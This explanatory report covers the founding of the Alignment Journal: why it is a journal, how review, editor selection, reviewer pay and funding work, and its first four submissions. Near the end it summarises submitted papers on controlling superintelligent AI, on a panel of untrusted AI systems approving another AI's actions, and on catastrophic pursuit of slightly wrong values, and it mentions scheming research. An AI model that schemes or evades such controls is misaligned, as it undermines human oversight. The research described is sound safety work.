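A good example is Abram Demski's paper "Communication & Trust", which is about updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before observing anything. Demski asks when an agent using this theory would want to keep using it rather than rewrite itself. In the ordinary abstract, Demski explains that earlier proofs relied on strong assumptions and offers a new attempt. The reviewer, Daniel Herrmann, warned that the new theorems also rely on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for surprising mathematics might find the proofs anticlimactic. Herrmann also noted that the framework treats two copies of an agent that see different things the same way as one agent that might have seen either. This suits updateless theories better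 than their rivals. A reader who wants a neutral way to compare decision theories can learn from Herrmann's comments, in a minute or two, that the paper doesn't quite offer one.

Another reviewer, Rif Saurous, wrote about a mathematical model in which an AI system suddenly acquires general abilities once it is large enough. Saurous pointed out two limitations of a kind that authors rarely mention in their own abstracts: the paper doesn't explain why this happens at a threshold, and nobody yet knows which parameter values are realistic.

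The organisers had expected authors and reviewers to argue over the wording, but there was very little conflict. The organisers estimated the cost at about $850 per paper, assuming 2.5 reviews at an average of $300 and one reviewer abstract. Reviewers sent their first reports promptly but answered authors slowly once the conference was over. The conference deadline could explain this pattern as easily as the payments could. By April 2026 the organisers had not yet issued the payments or asked reviewers what they thought of them, and had no unpaid group for comparison. ODYSSEY therefore provided good evidence that reviewers can write useful abstracts, but hardly any evidence that payment makes reviewers more careful.

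### Why the founders chose a journal

In early 2026 Dan MacKinlay, a former researcher at Australia's national science agency, and Jess Riedel, a scientist at NTT Research, announced the Alignment Journal in *An Alignment Journal: Coming Soon*. In April Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues published detailed plans in *An Alignment Journal: Features and policies*. They gave four reasons for preferring a journal to another conference:

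1. They wanted to publish papers continuously, and a conference with one deadline a year would make authors wait.
2. Organising a meeting takes a lot of work that does nothing to improve the reviews.
3. A conference can recruit reviewers from the people who submit papers, but the founders wanted many of theirs to come from neighbouring disciplines.
4. Deadlines make authors and reviewers work faster but also make reviews sloppier. The founders thought they could get speed by paying reviewers for it and by setting periodic deadlines for awards.

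The third reason comes fairly directly from ILIAD, where authors reviewed each other's papers. The founders dropped the meeting, but researchers can still meet and recruit newcomers at ILIAD, which is now the journal's sister project. Frickel and Gross would consider this the most useful thing about a conference.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn by trial and error, reached a similar conclusion in the same month that the Alignment Journal opened. Papers at their main specialist conference had always appeared in a journal, but the organisers had reviewed them in one yearly batch. On 29 October the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) announced that it would take submissions all year. Its editors explained that assigning every reviewer at once had led them to choose people who were available but not always experts. They also had to make every decision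 on the same day, even if a reviewer had not delivered a report. Authors whose papers are accepted by a set date, probably in May 2027, will present them at that year's conference.

Riedel and colleagues also argued that alignment had no good home at existing conferences. AAAI's alignment track is a partial exception, but it has one deadline a year. Three other meetings are closer to AI safety than the general conferences are, but none of them does what the founders wanted:

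- The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), which began in 2023, is an ordinary archival conference. Referees select the papers and the IEEE publishes them. Its audience is mostly people who work on the security, privacy and reliability of machine learning, so a paper about stealing a model's training data would fit better than one about decision theory.
- The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. It brings researchers together with policymakers and civil society groups, and many of them come to discuss what governments should do.
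- The Technical AI Safety Conference is the least formal. According to the Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *Open calls for papers*, its third meeting took place in Oxford on 14 May 2026, admission was free, and people of any background could come, whether or not they had done research. The call for papers closed on 1 May. In 13 days, organisers can pick interesting talks, but they can't have referees check proofs and authors correct them.

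### From non-archival to archival

The ILIAD proceedings let authors publish the same paper elsewhere, but the Alignment Journal does not. Riedel and colleagues gave three reasons for the change: researchers respect archival publications more, readers who look for a good paper will see the journal's name on it, and a fast journal can publish the permanent version before citations are split among several drafts.

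They also acknowledged that authors who distrust a new journal may not want to risk a paper on it, since they can't get its reviews without giving up the right to publish elsewhere. A doctoral student who publishes a strong theorem in the Alignment Journal can't submit it afterwards to ICML, whose name any hiring committee in machine learning will recognise. The scheme that lets authors present JMLR and TMLR papers at the big conferences doesn't include the new journal either. Established professors have less to lose, so the journal may at first attract them more easily than the students who most need detailed reviews.

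The editors relaxed the rule by adopting JMLR's policy on extended papers, so a student could publish at ICML first and later send the journal a substantially deeper account. FAccT lets each author choose between archival and non-archival publication. That approach would have been easier on nervous authors, but the journal would not have had a permanent paper of its own when an author chose the non-archival option.

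### How a paper goes through review

The process combines parts of a traditional journal and an internet forum. Some details below come from the April plans, which Riedel and colleagues called tentative.

1. The author posts the paper on a preprint server such as arXiv or PhilPapers, under her own name, and submits it in any format.
2. One of eight senior editors decides whether it fits the journal. If it does, the senior editor usually finds an action editor to run the review.
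3. The paper appears on the journal's home page with the number of reviewers found so far. Anyone can nominate themselves or someone else to review it, and the editors choose among them on the basis of expertise. Authors can also suggest reviewers, but the editors will usually invite no more than one of these.
4. The reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the author doesn't know who they are. They discuss the paper in a private online conversation, and the author can answer quickly, without waiting for an editor to pass messages on.
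5. If the editors accept the paper, one reviewer writes the reviewer abstract, which the journal now calls a review summary. Authors don't have to agree with it. If they can't bear it and can't persuade the editors to change it, they can withdraw the paper.
6. The journal then publishes the reviewers' names by default. If it rejects the paper, the names stay secret, but the author may publish the conversation to show that the reviews were unfair.

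The founders let reviewers nominate themselves instead of assigning them at random. A forum attracts comments from the people most interested in a subject, and the founders wanted to keep that advantage while letting an editor exclude people who don't know the subject. They cite SciPost Physics, a successful journal that publicly invites any researcher to report on the papers it is reviewing. A volunteer may be the author's friend or rival, but so may a reviewer the author suggests, and many journals already accept such suggestions.

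The public list has a drawback for authors. If a paper disappears from the list and is never published, anyone can infer that the editors rejected it or the author withdrew it. The founders had heard mostly favourable opinions of this arrangement, along with some objections. ICLR also reveals who wrote rejected papers, and its submissions still grew, though it had far more prestige to offer in return.

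Reviewers at the new journal will always know whose paper they are reading. The founders thought it hopeless to hide authors' names when most papers are already online and a language model can often guess who wrote the rest. They are right about many papers, but showing names revives the objection that Hanna Wallach made to LeCun's plan at NIPS. A reviewer may be more patient with a difficult proof by a well-known theorist than with the same proof by a stranger. This bias could most hurt independent researchers, whom the journal particularly wants to attract.

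The Alignment Journal's preprint rule would conflict with arXiv's restrictions on position papers and review articles, but the editors exempt types of paper that the appropriate server refuses. A researcher can therefore submit a conceptual paper to the journal first and, if the editors accept it, offer it to arXiv afterwards as a peer-reviewed article.

### The editors

JMLR succeeded largely because people already respected in machine learning lent their names to it, and the Alignment Journal's founders have tried to gather similar support on a smaller scale. The senior editors include Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who wrote "The Off-Switch Game" and now chairs AAAI's alignment track, the philosopher Seth Lazar, and Benjamin Van Roy, who works at Stanford and Google DeepMind. The seven advisers include Paul Christiano, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, and Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields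 Medal in 2026 and works on AI safety at OpenAI.

The senior editors control scholarly decisions, while Riedel and MacKinlay run the operation. The advisers are well known, but they don't normally handle papers, so publication doesn't show that anyone of their standing has read the article. Their one practical task is hearing complaints against the editors, which an adviser can agree to do as ombudsman. This is useful in a field where most of the possible referees know each other.

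### What the journal will publish

The editors want work on the scientific foundations of understanding, predicting and steering AI systems. A paper must make a claim that would still matter if the particular model, dataset or benchmark it used no longer existed. This can be a theorem, an impossibility result or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The editors welcome experiments that test a claim of this kind.

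The editors reject several common types of paper without review:

- interpretability results that report what the authors found in a model, but make no formal claim about what such findings can establish
- tests of what models can do, or tend to do, with no theoretical or conceptual advance
- benchmarks and datasets
- training techniques that lack a principled basis and that the authors judge mainly by performance
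- attacks and defences that don't engage with theory
- research agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution
- surveys without deep synthesis

"The Off-Switch Game" would have suited the journal well, since its result holds for any agent that is uncertain about what a human wants. The journal would turn away the doctoral student who worked out how small language models do addition, unless she had also proved something about what researchers can learn from such a circuit. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" might have been a borderline case, although it influenced the field more than most theorems have.

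Papers that pass must meet three further criteria. The claims must be correct, with serious caveats given due prominence. The paper must improve people's principled understanding of intelligent systems. It should also be the most valuable thing that at least some alignment researchers could read now. This third criterion brings back the disagreements about importance that TMLR tries to avoid, but the founders include it because researchers can already find more correct papers than they have time to read.

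The editors particularly want negative results, including refutations of published papers and failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the author can explain the failure. The journal is therefore one of the few places in or near machine learning where researchers can formally publish work showing that another paper is wrong. A refutation must still be of theoretical interest, so the policy won't help much with flawed experiments.

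### Objections to the scope

Most current safety research is empirical, so the journal excludes a large part of its own field. A reader asked whether it would publish replications of experiments, and one of the organisers replied that they had no plans to, because they wanted to keep the scope tight at the start. The organiser also suspected that replication matters less in machine learning than in the physical sciences. Early scheming research gives some reason to doubt this, because its controls were weak and the easiest way to check its results is to repeat the experiments with better ones.

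Another reader asked whether the editors would accept experiments based on their plans, as *Cortex* does with registered reports. Riedel thought this a low priority because selective publication affects theoretical papers less than psychology, and compared it to registering a plan for numerical mathematics. This is reasonable for theorems, but the editors also invite rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced AI systems. A researcher who tries fifty prompts and reports only the three with alarming results is reporting selectively, as Bem's critics suspected he did. Elsewhere Riedel has argued that a single journal can't solve the problem, since authors who dislike the rule will submit to a competitor. But the record of the *European Journal of Parapsychology* suggests that one journal can do some good by giving priority to studies planned in advance.

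Philosophers had the opposite worry. A reader who considered most of the important questions in alignment philosophical asked whether the journal would take speculative philosophy that wasn't yet clear even to its author. Riedel answered that a new technical journal takes a risk by publishing in fields with less objective standards, and that "even a slight perception of softness could hurt us". This argument concerns legitimacy rather than rigour, and Riedel accepted that a journal that excluded the work that matters would be pointless, but said that the journal could review a subject well only if it had a good editor for it. The final scope welcomes moral philosophy and metaethics, and Lazar is one of the senior editors, so precise philosophical arguments could now be accepted, though very speculative ones probably won't be.

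A third complaint was about how the founders wrote. One reader of the first announcement thought it addressed LessWrong more than the wider research community. Another listed phrases, such as "credibly status-accruing" and "counterfactually positive impact", that would make most academics think the announcement was not written for them. Riedel replied that this was how the founders tended to talk, and promised more conventional wording. The journal's home page is now plain enough. The wording matters because the journal depends on referees from neighbouring disciplines, who will decide from a page or two whether it is a serious scientific venture.

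### Paying the reviewers

Most journals don't pay referees, so a busy expert has little reason to spend two days on someone else's proof. In April, Riedel and colleagues proposed a fee schedule as a starting point. The table shows the fees for a 20-page paper.

| | Standard review in three weeks | Excellent review in two weeks, plus reviewer abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Base pay: $100, plus $20 for each of 20 pages | $500 | $500 |
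| Base pay doubled for an excellent review | none | $500 |
| $100 for each week before the four-week deadline | $100 | $200 |
| Reviewer abstract | none | $300 |
| **Total** | **$600** | **$1,500** |

Under this proposal, reviewing a paper with two standard reviewers and one excellent one would cost $2,700, a little below the $3,000 that the founders thought reasonable as an average. They estimated that a typical research paper in the United States costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce, mostly in salaries, so spending $3,000 on reviewing would add 1.5% to 6%. According to the journal's home page when it opened in October, reviewers are paid and get a bonus for early reviews, but the page did not list any rates.

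The schedule rewards care more than speed. A reviewer who spends another week turning a standard report on this paper into an excellent one loses $100 for the delay and gains $500 for the quality. But an editor who hasn't checked the proof can't easily tell whether a referee checked every line or just wrote a long, confident report. If the editors mistake length for quality, as people did in the experiment Nihar Shah described, the fees will reward padding.

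The founders listed several other risks. Payment might drive out the goodwill on which reviewing depends. They cited a study of Israeli nurseries, where parents arrived late more often after the nurseries introduced a fine for lateness, apparently because they felt they were paying for the service. Reviewers might quarrel with editors over fees, editors might be generous to their friends, and outsiders might see the arrangement as a way for researchers to pocket charitable donations. Some of the people best qualified to review, including most staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, can't accept the money, so the founders proposed to give it to a charity of the reviewer's choice instead.

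None of these is a reason not to try, and the founders said they would change or abandon the payments if they had bad effects. They also promised to publish figures on review times and author satisfaction, but these won't measure whether paid reviewers catch more mistakes. To learn that, the editors would have to do something like plant errors in a few papers, or pay only some reviewers.

### Who pays for the journal

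The journal's funding comes from a small part of the philanthropic world. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools donations from several people, paid for the first year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also contributed, as did Riedel's employer, NTT Research, which gave in-kind support. The journal does not charge authors. In the first announcement, the founders acknowledged that their funders would "naturally influence" how it developed.

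One reader asked what would happen if AI companies offered money to try to make the research they favoured more prestigious. Riedel replied that the money wouldn't be worth the bias, real and apparent, that would come with it. The journal would have to print a disclosure on every paper by an employee of the company and ensure that the editor and reviewers were independent. Riedel thought donations from individual employees were more likely, and was willing to consider them. Riedel wasn't worried about depending on a compromised source, because the journal would attract many donors if it succeeded and wouldn't need them if it failed.

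FAccT's experience suggests this is a little optimistic, since even that successful conference got most of its sponsorship from companies. But a journal costs much less than a conference with travel grants, so it can survive on fewer donors. Refusing company money also doesn't end companies' involvement, because several of the editors and advisers work for Google DeepMind or OpenAI. In April the founders said they still had to decide the rules on conflicts of interest.

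### AI help with reviewing

The founders let authors and reviewers use language models freely, but hold them as responsible for an AI's mistakes as they would be for repeating a colleague's false claim. The founders considered buying a report on each paper from a specialised service such as Refine, which charges $30 to $50 and takes about half an hour. Reviewers would see this report only after submitting their own, so that it didn't shape their first impressions.

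AAAI tried something similar for its 2026 conference, giving each of the 22,977 main-track papers under full review one clearly labelled AI review, without a score, for less than a dollar per paper. Authors and reviewers who answered a survey rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, with the biggest advantage in finding technical errors. Their most common complaint was that the AI judged novelty and importance badly. In such surveys, as in editors' opinions of a review, people can mistake thoroughness for accuracy.

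In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton tested judgement more directly in *TASTE*. They gave language models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, had them choose one from each pair, and compared the choices with those of experts. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, while the researchers estimated that humans would agree 77% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from chance. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

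These results are surprising for systems that can prove famous theorems, and they matter to a journal that asks whether a paper is worth reading now. They suggest that the editors can use AI to look for a broken step in a proof, but should leave people to judge whether the paper is worth reading. The evidence is limited, because choosing between two plans is different from judging a finished paper. The human figure is also only 77%, so experts would disagree about nearly one pair in four. A model can't predict expert opinion perfectly when experts disagree this often, and a paper that fails the journal's third criterion might have passed with different experts.

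### The first submissions

The Alignment Journal's founders had hoped to take their first submissions in April 2026 at the earliest. They began by inviting selected authors to submit. On 22 October, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that anyone could submit. That day, the journal's home page listed four papers under review and none published. The editors had found three of the nine reviewers they wanted, and two papers had no reviewers yet.

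The four papers give an idea of what the editors mean by foundations. An earlier theorem showed that any sufficiently capable and general agent must contain a model of its surroundings, and one paper extends this result to agents that act partly at random and can't see everything. Another is about when an AI that has learned an almost correct version of human values would still cause a catastrophe by pursuing that version too hard. A third surveys about twenty proposals for controlling a superintelligent AI, focusing on why each might not work.

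The last paper is about letting a panel of AI systems approve another AI's actions when none of them is fully trustworthy. Each member reports whether an action would be better, by its own standards, than a safe default. Suppose that what the human wants is a weighted sum of what the members want, with no negative weights. If every member prefers the action to the default, each term in the sum is positive or zero, so the action can't leave the human worse off. The paper also proves a more general version, in which the panel can ignore up to *k* objections as long as the same condition holds after removing any *k* members. Checking the proof doesn't require an experiment on a particular model, but it doesn't establish whether real AI systems ever satisfy the condition, and the paper includes tests of some.

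A general machine learning conference might well have accepted this paper, since it has both a theorem and experiments. The survey would be harder to publish elsewhere, and the editors had found two of the three reviewers they wanted for it. The founders aim to publish papers about a month after submission. Their proposed deadline for a first report was four weeks, so to meet that aim, many reviewers will have to report early enough to earn the bonus.
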